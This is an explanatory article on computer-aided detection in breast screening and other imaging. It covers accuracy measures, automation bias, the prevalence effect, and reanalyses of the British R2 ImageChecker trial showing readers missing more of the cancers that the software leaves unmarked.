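# How computer-aided detection affects clinicians' vigilance and accuracy

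## What computer-aided detection is and how reading is measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on a medical image or video that may show disease and leaves the decision to the clinician. It was first widely used in mammography, X-ray imaging of the breast, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a product in 1998. Similar software is now used on chest X-rays, CT scans and the live video of a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel. CAD is meant to catch what a clinician overlooks, but clinicians who rely on it may search less carefully and so miss more of what it fails to mark.

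Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes follow women for years and eventually learn which of them had cancer.

### What a screening reader does

The reader is the clinician who interprets the image. In breast screening, the reader looks at a set of X-ray images, usually from a woman without symptoms, and decides whether to return her to routine screening or recall her for further tests. The work is quick and repetitive. An average reading takes 59 seconds, according to earlier work cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). In England, the National Health Service (NHS) guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening cases.

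Nearly all of those women are healthy. A companion NHS document on interval cancers, also titled *Breast screening* (2024), reports that screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women screened. About 3 more women per 1,000 have an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. At those rates, a reader with 4,000 screening cases a year sees about 36 in which the programme detects cancer, fewer than one a week.

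A reader can fail to report a cancer that is visible on the image. Researchers who record eye movements sort these misses into three kinds, a classification that *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* credits to Kundel and colleagues. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough to have noticed the lesion but judges it harmless. Early work on chest X-rays set the boundary between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking. By that rule, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The cut-off is a proxy, since nobody can observe the moment a reader notices a lesion. Other methods give a different split. *Error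 and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of radiological errors to perception and the rest to misinterpretation. A CAD mark can correct a search error, but it helps much less when the reader has already seen the lesion and dismissed it.

Estimates of how many cancers readers overlook depend heavily on who reviews the old images, and how. The NHS document on interval cancers reports that 80% were not visible on the previous mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% were cancers most readers would have caught. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (2025) reviewed 476 British interval cancers and classed 59% as visible in hindsight, but only 5% as suspicious. The two reviews therefore give roughly similar figures for plain oversights but different ones for faint signs. Seven per cent of 3 per 1,000 is about one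 woman in every 5,000 screened, which leaves few such cancers for an aid to catch. An aid might also catch some screen-detected cancers earlier, because they may have been visible at the previous screen. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* cites studies in which up to half of all interval and screen-detected cancers had left some trace on earlier images, though many of those traces looked benign.

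### From image to mark

A second guidance document from the FDA describes the stages of a typical program. The software first processes the image, for example by filtering out noise and separating the organ from its surroundings. It then measures features of regions in the image, such as shape and size. A classifier, a rule for combining those measurements, gives each candidate region a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software marks the region. The reader then looks at the marked region and decides whether it is significant.

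The choice of threshold trades missed lesions against false marks. For one early mammography system, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes settings that detected about 85% of masses and 98% of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can signal cancer), with 1.5 false marks per woman for masses and 1.0 for calcifications. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks of such tools, says that the market leader of the time, R2 ImageChecker, had a reported sensitivity of up to 90% and averaged about two marks per case in one study. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the system would make about 2,000 marks per 1,000 women to detect cancer in four or five of them. Readers using early CAD therefore had to dismiss most marks. In a study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009),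 radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

A software miss is a real lesion that the software fails to mark. Alberdi and colleagues count a miss both when the image has no marks and when it has marks only in the wrong places.

Regulators treat finding a lesion and judging it as separate tasks. Detection software directs the reader's attention to a place, while diagnostic software also gives a probability of disease or names the disease. In practice, the two categories have always overlapped. Early programs relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, and clinicians used them both to find lesions and to tell benign tissue from malignant (*Application of artificial intelligence in predicting lymph node metastasis in breast cancer*, 2023). The early mammography system with the 85% and 98% settings also varied the size of its marks with the estimated likelihood of cancer. Current systems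 use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from large sets of images which patterns are associated with cancer, and many attach an explicit score to what they find.

*Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* (2024) used an R2 product and a deep-learning product, Lunit INSIGHT, on the same kind of image. R2 marked calcifications with a triangle, a mass with an asterisk, and both together with a cross, while Lunit outlined or coloured the region and gave it an abnormality score from 0 to 100%.

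Some systems also score the whole examination. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes one, Transpara, which combines its local findings into a single score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of screening mammograms, so a 10 places an examination in the most suspicious tenth. Among 1,000 women of whom 5 have cancer, about 100 will score 10, and at least 95 of those have no cancer. A low score gives the reader explicit reassurance, whereas early CAD could reassure only by leaving the image unmarked.

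### Ways of combining reader and software

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on how manufacturers should test these products, distinguishes two ways to use them. In second-reader use, the clinician completes an ordinary interpretation before seeing the software's marks. Under American rules for early mammography CAD, radiologists had to follow this order and were not to drop a finding of their own because the software had left it unmarked. In concurrent use, the marks are available from the start, though in one variant they appear only when the reader asks for them.

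Other arrangements change how many people read the images. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most other countries use double reading, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). In double reading, two readers interpret every examination, and a third reader or a panel arbitrates if they disagree. Double reading is mandatory in England, where the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, though paperwork sometimes reveals it. In the Dutch programme, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%. That works out at seven or eight additional recalls for each additional cancer detected.

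Software can replace one of the two readers, with a human arbitrating when it disagrees with the other, or it can sort the examinations before anyone reads them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies and describes several versions of sorting. In the most extreme version, the software clears low-scoring examinations without a human looking at the images. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The readers saw the software's marks only on examinations that scored 8 or higher.

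Another option is to hide the software's output from the readers until they have finished. In the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, the two readers and any arbitrators reached their decision unaided. The software's output was shown only if it recommended recall and they had not, and those cases went to an extra human review.

When an American radiologist reads alone and becomes less vigilant because of the software, there is no second reader to catch a missed finding, as there might be in a double-reading programme. The number of readers also affects how the software's benefit is judged, since software that improves on one reader may only equal two.

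### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examination the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examination the reader calls negative. The recall rate is the share of all women called back, and the positive predictive value is the share of those called back who turn out to have cancer. Suppose 1,000 women attend, 5 of them have cancer, and the reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91%. The reader would be expected to call back about 94 women, about 4 of whom have cancer, which gives a recall rate of about 9.4% and a positive predictive value of about 4.5%.

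| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4.25 | 89.55 | 93.80 |
| Not recalled | 0.75 | 905.45 | 906.20 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The fractions are averages, so 4.25 per 1,000 means 17 cancers found and 3 missed among 4,000 women. The recall rate is 9.4%. The positive predictive value is 4.25 divided by 93.80, or 4.5%. About 21 of every 22 recalled women therefore do not have cancer, even though the reader correctly clears 91% of healthy women.

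The table also shows why harm from CAD is hard to detect in practice. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 80%, the reader would miss one more cancer in every 4,000 women. If specificity fell by one percentage point, the reader would falsely recall about 40 more of those women. A clinic would notice the extra recalls within weeks but might never notice the missed cancer. Even a study of 10,000 women would include only about 50 cancers at this prevalence, so a five-point fall in sensitivity would mean only two or three more missed cancers.

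Researchers avoid the problem with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a chosen set of cases whose true diagnosis the researchers know. The set usually contains a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. The FDA accepts such enrichment but cautions that it will probably change how readers behave. It also recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same images, so that readers do not remember them.

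Outside the laboratory, measuring sensitivity requires follow-up, because a missed cancer comes to light only later. England counts interval cancers for 36 months, while American studies commonly stop at one year and so record fewer misses. If every English interval cancer is treated as a miss, 9 cancers found and 3 missed give a sensitivity of 75%, although most of those 3 were invisible at the time of the screen. Many trials therefore first report the cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, which needs no follow-up. However, this rate also depends on how much cancer there is in the population. At the Scottish site that de Vries and colleagues studied, ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 8.0 in an earlier study there. They suggest varying incidence, screening delays after the pandemic, or readers' knowledge that they were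 in a study as possible explanations.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off within a single reader, who can find more cancers by recalling more women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates this effect from skill. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold of suspicion. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen woman without it. An area of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the simplest textbook model, where suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer, the reader in the table could lower the threshold until specificity fell to 87% and reach a sensitivity of about 89% without changing the area. If CAD raises both sensitivity and recalls in a study, the readers may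 only have lowered their threshold.

Colonoscopy has its own measure, the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth). The ADR doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. It also counts patients rather than growths, so a doctor who finds one of a patient's three adenomas scores the same as one who finds all three.

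### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own observation. Mosier and colleagues introduced the term in 1998 in research on pilots in a simulated flight, as Alberdi and colleagues recount, and divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, as when a reader does not recall a woman with a visible cancer because the software left it unmarked. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. The two are harder to tell apart when the software gives scores. A reader who sends home a woman with cancer because her examination scored 2 out of 10 has missed what the software missed and has also accepted wrong advice.

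Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability that follows regular use of an aid. The idea is older than medical AI. In 1983 Bainbridge pointed out that industrial automation left operators with the hardest tasks, such as taking over in an emergency, but took away the practice they needed for them.

Omission and commission errors need different tests. To measure omission errors, researchers have to show readers lesions that the software missed and compare their results with unaided reading of the same cases. A poor score on unmarked cancers proves little by itself, because cancers that the software misses tend to be hard for people too. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) found that readers working without CAD made more mistakes on the cases that CAD got wrong. To measure commission errors, researchers need cases on which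 the software gives wrong advice, again with an unaided comparison. A study that reports only average accuracy can miss both kinds of error, since the help from correct marks may offset the harm from missing or false ones.

Researchers have to measure deskilling with the software off. They can compare clinicians' unaided work before and after a period of regular use, or compare it with the work of colleagues who never had the aid. A reader might make omission errors every day with the software on and still read as well without it as they did before they started using it.

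## How an aid can lower a clinician's detection in theory

The designers of the early mammography software assumed that CAD could not make a reader miss a cancer. They expected the reader to search the image as usual while the software searched it separately, and the reader to then judge every lesion that either had found with equal care. If readers work this way, CAD can help them find more cancers and cannot cause them to miss any. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes the label of the R2 ImageChecker, according to which the device did not increase the potential for missed lesions when radiologists used it as labelled.

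In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) doubted that readers keep to this scheme. Noticing a lesion and judging it may not be separate steps, and readers may judge a marked lesion differently from one they found alone. The researchers' model therefore leaves open how the software affects the reader.

### The reliability model

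The approach comes from reliability engineering, in which engineers calculate how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. Here the system is the reader plus the software, and its only output is the decision to recall or not. Strigini and colleagues wrote their equation for missed cancers. Turned round to give sensitivity, it is:

S = c × S(marked) + (1 − c) × S(missed)

In this equation, c is the share of cancers the software marks correctly, S(marked) is the reader's sensitivity on those cancers, and S(missed) is the reader's sensitivity on the cancers the software misses.

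The equation holds for any reader, since it only splits the cancers into two groups. Let U(marked) and U(missed) be the same reader's sensitivities on those two groups without the aid. CAD raises overall sensitivity only if the gain on marked cancers outweighs the loss on missed ones:

c × [S(marked) − U(marked)] > (1 − c) × [U(missed) − S(missed)]

Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 cancers. Without CAD, a reader finds 72 of those 90 and 8 of the 10 that the software misses. With CAD, the reader finds 76 of the marked cancers but only 5 of the unmarked ones. The total rises from 80 to 81, but the reader now overlooks half of the cancers that the software misses, up from a fifth. Because the software marks nine times as many cancers as it misses, a gain of one percentage point on marked cancers offsets a loss of nine points on unmarked ones.

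Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that an aid can lower the risk for the average patient and still raise it for women of a particular age or ethnic group, if the software does badly on that group.

The example overstates CAD's potential benefit because it assumes that the reader finds 80% of both the cancers the software marks and those it misses. Human and software errors are correlated, as Povyakalo and colleagues found in data from a British trial of R2 ImageChecker. Suppose the unaided reader still finds 80 cancers in 100, but only 4 of the 10 that the software misses. The software then marks 14 of the 20 cancers the reader overlooks, rather than 18, which reduces the most that CAD could add by more than a fifth. The correlation also limits the harm, because the reader would have found only 4 of the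 software's misses unaided, rather than 8, and so has fewer detections to lose.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a covariance. The chance that reader and software both miss a cancer is the product of their separate chances of missing it, plus the covariance. Here that is 10% × 20% + 4%, or 6%, three times the 2% expected if their errors were independent.

Better software may therefore do little for the reader. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers. Nine in ten cancers are easy and one in ten is difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the software has marked and 18% of those it hasn't. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. Overall, the reader misses 189 cancers in every 1,000.

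Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold would lower the reader's misses only to 187, because readers find most easy cancers anyway. The same tenfold cut on difficult cancers would lower them to 171. Even if the software marked every cancer, 166 would still be missed because the reader would dismiss some marked lesions. Sorkin and Woods argued in 1985, according to a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, that tuning an automatic detector as if it worked alone does not always give the best results for the person and the detector together.

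These predictions hold only if readers respond to marks as they did before. If readers come to trust the improved software and search less, S(missed) falls, which cancels some or all of the improvement. The model can't predict how large that fall would be.

### What a missing mark is worth

A reader is partly right to be reassured by an unmarked image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, cite a sensitivity of about 90% for R2 ImageChecker. The software left 27% of the normal cases in their set unmarked. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, those figures give the following averages per 1,000 women.

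| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4.50 | 726.35 | 730.85 | 6.2 per 1,000 |
| Not marked | 0.50 | 268.65 | 269.15 | 1.9 per 1,000 |
| All women | 5 | 995 | 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance of cancer with and without a mark from the aid. A mark raises the chance only from 5 to 6.2 per 1,000, because nearly three quarters of healthy women also get one. The absence of a mark lowers it to 1.9 per 1,000. A mark therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.2, while a missing mark divides them by 2.7, so the missing mark is more informative.

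The chance of cancer in an unmarked image depends on how many normal cases the software leaves unmarked. In the British trial's test sets, that share ranged from 23% to 41%, which would put the chance between 2.2 and 1.2 per 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the software left no marks on any image where it missed a cancer. In those sets, most of the missed cancers were in images with marks in the wrong place, so the chance of cancer in an unmarked image was probably even lower.

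Some reliance on missing marks is rational. Suppose a reader recalls women whose chance of cancer is at least 2%, and sees a faint shadow that would normally mean a 3% chance. If the software leaves the image unmarked, and detects this sort of lesion as well as any other, the chance drops to about 1.1%. By the reader's own standard, the woman can then be sent home. Under the American rule for early CAD, the reader had to ignore the missing mark. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe such an instruction as possibly "normatively incorrect", meaning that readers who obeyed it would make worse decisions than they could.

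The software can mislead a reader who applies its average record to a kind of lesion it detects poorly. A missing mark is reassuring only if the software leaves a smaller share of those cancers unmarked than of normal images. In the example from Strigini and colleagues, the software misses 41% of difficult cancers and leaves the images of 27% of healthy women unmarked. If all the missed cancers were on unmarked images, a missing mark should make the reader slightly more suspicious of a difficult cancer. But an uncertain reader most wants a second opinion on difficult lesions.

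Reliance also does harm when readers treat a low risk as no risk. The unmarked images in the table contain a tenth of all the cancers. If a reader skimmed them and sensitivity on those cancers fell from 80% to 40%, the reader would miss 4 more cancers in every 100. Sensitivity on cancers in the marked images would have to rise by about 4.4 percentage points to make up for this. That might be possible if the reader spent the saved time studying the marked images, but the women would be worse off if it only shortened the working day.

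Experience does little to correct a reader's excessive trust in unmarked images, because the reader gets constant evidence that they are safe and almost none that they can be dangerous. A reader with 4,000 screening cases a year would see about 1,077 unmarked images. Two of these would contain a cancer, and the reader might not learn of either until much later.

Trusting a missing mark can make sense in the clinic but also fail badly in a reader study. If half the women in the test set have cancer and the software performs as before, 27% of those with unmarked images have cancer. Readers who trust a missing mark as much as usual will then miss many cancers, and the result will overstate the harm this habit does in ordinary work.

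People do not seem to be good at working out the chance of cancer from the software's result when researchers give them the relevant numbers. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes a test of 28 radiologists and 25 lay volunteers. They saw no images, but for each imaginary mammogram they learned the prevalence of cancer (0.5% or 5%), the software's sensitivity (95% or 100%), its false-positive rate (from 5% to 95%) and whether it had marked the image as positive. They then moved a slider to estimate the chance of cancer.

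Both groups overestimated the chance of cancer, by an average of 30 percentage points for the radiologists and 37 for the volunteers. They did so even when the software was 100% sensitive and had classified the image as negative, which meant the chance of cancer was zero. Prevalence made no significant difference to the radiologists' estimates. In a separate task, which only the volunteers did, they recalled 38% of the women whose images the software had classified as negative.

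Both groups in the experiment gave a negative result too little weight, which on its face points away from excessive trust in such results. But working readers don't calculate from printed rates. They learn how the software behaves over thousands of images, and may well end up judging how informative a missing mark is better or worse than the groups did. The experiment is more relevant to needless recalls than to missed cancers.

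### Why readers might miss more

The idea that people relax when a machine is monitoring for them came from aviation. In 1981 Wiener asked a seminar on air safety whether "complacency" was a useful term. Mosier and colleagues found automation bias in pilots, and in 1999 Skitka and colleagues replicated the result with students on a simulated monitoring task. They told the students that the aid could fail and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and Skitka and colleagues attributed the students' omission errors to complacency or reduced vigilance.

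The 2009 review by Alberdi and colleagues cites Moray's objection that calling operators "complacent" blames them for what may be a fault in the tool. Mammogram readers also have only an ambiguous image to consult, not a perfectly reliable instrument. The review describes several other ways an aid can lead a clinician to miss a target, some of which don't require trust in the software.

The explanation closest to complacency is that readers stop searching early. They leave part of the image unexamined because they see no marks or look mainly where the marks are. If so, they would spend less time on unmarked areas with CAD than without it, and they would never look at many of the lesions they miss, including some fairly obvious ones.

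A reader can also find a lesion and then decide that it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Hartswood and colleagues watched readers use a missing mark as evidence against recall, according to the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues. Even before the marks appear, a reader who knows they are coming may provisionally pass a borderline case that they would have recalled when working alone, and wait to see whether the software marks it. If no mark appears, the reader does not recall the woman, and has done so without breaking a rule or changing a decision.

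If reinterpretation is the main cause, readers should look long enough at the lesions they miss, and most of the extra misses should be borderline cases. Readers should also recall fewer healthy women with ambiguous features, but less searching could cause that too, so eye movements are a better way to tell the two explanations apart.

False marks could do harm even if readers don't rely on the software. Readers tend to want an explanation for each mark, which takes time and attention away from the rest of the image. They may even dismiss a correct mark because it sits among several obviously false ones. This overload should increase with the number of false marks and with time pressure, and it should lead readers to miss some correctly marked cancers. The losses should be smallest on unmarked images, where there is nothing to dismiss, whereas early stopping and reinterpretation should do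 the most harm on those images.

Readers may also try less hard because they no longer feel solely responsible. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens in groups. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that just having an aid available could have the same effect, even on someone who doesn't trust it. If so, performance should fall as soon as readers know the software is running, whatever it marks, and on easy and difficult images alike. Researchers could test this by telling readers that software will check their work and never showing them its output.

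These differences affect which remedies would prevent the misses. Requiring readers to record a decision before the marks appear should stop them from cutting the search short because an image is unmarked. Also barring them from withdrawing a recall should prevent open reinterpretation. Neither rule would help if readers set a higher bar because they know the marks are coming, or if they feel less responsible. If false marks and time pressure cause the misses, the extra step could lead to more of them.

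### The prevalence effect

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, with or without software, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that searchers missed.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether working radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, so half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven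 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The false alarm rate was lower in the service (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but pace and interruptions may also have differed. The images had CAD overlays, which did not prevent a high miss rate.

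The usual explanation is that searchers who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and give up sooner. They move along the ROC curve without losing skill, and Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the area under the curve. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. In that study, 60 members of the public searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This evidence depends on lay people's reports of their own thoughts, and radiologists may differ. If the finding does apply to radiologists, CAD could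 help, because software has no lapses of attention and its marks could catch targets missed during such lapses.

The prevalence effect alone can't explain why a reader would do worse with CAD than without it on the same mix of cases, because the cancers are equally rare either way. It could contribute if readers learn that unmarked images contain fewer cancers and search them as they would for any rarer target. Readers should then miss more cancers as they gain experience with the software. The change in prevalence is small, though. In the example above, the absence of a mark lowers it from 5 to 1.9 per 1,000, and Evans and colleagues thought that even the increase in their study, from about 3 to 10 per 1,000, was unlikely to change how radiologists searched. Rarity probably does more to explain why screening readers miss visible cancers at all than why they might miss more with CAD.

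## Experiments with clinicians using early mammography software

Investigators ran the British trial of R2 ImageChecker to find out whether radiographers and other less qualified readers, helped by CAD, could replace a radiologist as second reader. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report the results in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read the same 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks on a paper printout and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which a panel later judged to have been visible. The investigators told readers to look at the films in the usual way before looking at the marks.

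CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity, and it did not improve the radiographers' performance. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment designed to favour the software. A film reader had previously missed each of the 44 cancers in the new set, and the investigators preferentially chose cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.3 to +6.4 points). Specificity rose from 86% to 87%.

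The two readings of a case could be as little as a week apart, although the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Readers may have remembered some cases, but each reader completed the sessions in a random order, so memory should not have favoured either condition.

### What the average concealed

The average could have been flat because readers ignored the marks or because gains on some cancers offset losses on others. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) went back to the trial's individual decisions to find out which.

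Without CAD, readers failed to recall a woman with cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those misses. If readers had acted on every correct mark and lost nothing elsewhere, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by about half a percentage point. With CAD, readers' misses of correctly marked cancers fell only from 314 to 279, while their misses of cancers the software had missed rose from 427 to 445.

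With CAD, the miss rate fell from 14.0% to 12.4% on cancers the software marked and rose from 57.1% to 59.4% on cancers it didn't mark. Neither change is significant by itself. The pattern is clearer among the decisions that differed between a reader's two sessions. On marked cancers, 147 of these decisions were better with CAD and 113 were worse. On unmarked cancers, 73 were better and 89 were worse. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the test treats every decision as independent and the second group contains only 15 cancers. Much of the change was also noise, since the 422 changed decisions about women with cancer produced a net gain of only 18 correct decisions.

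The largest effect was on healthy women whose images the software left unmarked. Readers recalled these women 9.7% of the time with CAD and 15.5% without it. Of the four comparisons, only this one was statistically significant. It suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, which was correct for these women.

A reader can recall a woman with cancer because of the wrong part of the image, so recall decisions are a crude measure. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, therefore copied the readers' paper forms into a database and checked what the readers had circled. They set aside the cancers that every reader had recalled both with and without CAD, which left 45 cancers with 82 separate features. In about 13.5% of recalls, the reader had not marked the cancer as the suspicious area. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without. The percentage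 depends on one expert's view of where each cancer was and on the rule used to match marks to lesions.

The opposing effects were easier to see at the level of individual features. Readers were 2.0 points more likely to call a cancerous feature suspicious if the software had marked it, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Both changes were significant. False marks also influenced readers, making them 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless feature suspicious. The drop for unmarked cancerous features is better evidence of omission errors than the recall figures, since the same people judged the same features with and without the aid.

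### A test set full of software misses

The trial contained only about 15 cancers that the software had missed, and very few of those were on images with no marks. To study more of these misses, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) built a set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those. The researchers wanted to estimate how often readers err when the software does, so at first they planned no comparison with unaided reading.

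Twenty readers from the Taylor trial read the new set with CAD. The researchers made the set look like the earlier ones, with a similar number of correct marks, and did not warn the readers that the software would do much worse on it. Average sensitivity was 52%, compared with about 76% in the trial.

The cancers might simply have been harder to detect, so the researchers had 19 other readers read the same set without CAD. These readers reached 68%. Six of the most experienced then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers used their answers to class six of the 30 cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, so the remaining 24 give the fairer comparison.

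| Cancers judged visible | Number | Sensitivity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| No marks on the image | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The differences in the last three rows are statistically significant. The 21-point gap on unmarked images is the most relevant to omission errors, but it comes from only five cancers, so one or two unusual lesions could account for much of it.

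A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They could not have, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. If radiologists are the better readers, that imbalance should have helped the CAD group, though Taylor and colleagues had found no significant difference between professions. All 20 readers with CAD, and 11 of the others, had taken part in the earlier trial. Alberdi and colleagues could have used their unaided scores from that trial to check whether the CAD group was weaker to begin with, but they do not report doing so.

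The first row of the table gives some reason to suspect that the readers in the CAD group were weaker. They did 9 points worse even on cancers the software marked correctly. That difference could be due to chance. If it reflects weaker readers, the same weakness probably explains roughly 9 of the 21 points on unmarked images, which leaves about 12 for the missing marks. But CAD could also lower performance on marked cancers by distracting readers or making them feel less responsible, in which case it would account for the whole 21-point gap.

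The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women. Their specificity was 90%, against 86% in the other group. This difference was not significant overall, but it was among healthy women with unmarked images, whom readers correctly cleared 94% of the time with CAD and 88% without. So the group that missed more cancers on unmarked images also recalled fewer healthy women from them. In the textbook ROC model with equal bell curves, readers who find 33% of cancers at a specificity of 94% would find about 48% if they lowered their threshold for recall until specificity fell to 88%. On this model, a higher threshold accounts for about 15 of the 21 points' difference in cancers found, and a poorer ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue accounts for only 6. The calculation is weak evidence because it rests on five cancers, but it fits the idea that readers decided doubtful cases by the absence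 of a mark.

No reader using CAD recalled either of two women with invisible cancers, whereas six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. At least two of the expert judges could not see these cancers even with a magnifying glass, so the unaided readers were presumably reacting to something else on the image. This is further evidence that their apparently better detection was partly a greater willingness to recall.

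A higher threshold still leads to deaths if readers send home women whose cancers they would otherwise have acted on. How often that happens depends on how often the software fails to mark a visible cancer, and in this respect the test set was far from ordinary practice. The software had marked three quarters of the cancers in the Taylor trial but only a third in this set. Many readers seem not to have noticed the difference. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. These readers trusted the absence of a mark as they had learned to on easier material. The experiment is therefore some evidence of what can happen when an aid fails unexpectedly, but very little evidence of how many cancers a screening service would miss.

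### Whether the best readers lose most

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the Taylor data in 2013 to find out which readers CAD helped and which it hindered. They measured each cancer's difficulty, d, as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's ability, s, as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD. Ability is 0 for a reader who recalls women at random and 1 for a perfect reader, and the 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

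They then defined the impact of CAD for a given difficulty and ability:

impact = p(with CAD) − p(without CAD) = P(aided) − P(hindered)

Here p is the probability that the reader recalls the woman with cancer. A decision is "aided" if the reader recalls her only with CAD, and "hindered" if the reader recalls her only without it. Cancers that the reader recalls both times add equally to both probabilities and cancel out. Across the trial, about 7.4% of the decisions on cancers were aided and 6.8% were hindered, for an impact of +0.6 percentage points.

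To see how the impact varied, the researchers fitted two logistic regressions, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, one for the readings with CAD and one for those without. The candidate terms in each were d, s, their powers and their products. A stepwise procedure kept a term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers then subtracted one fitted probability from the other to estimate the impact for every combination of difficulty and ability.

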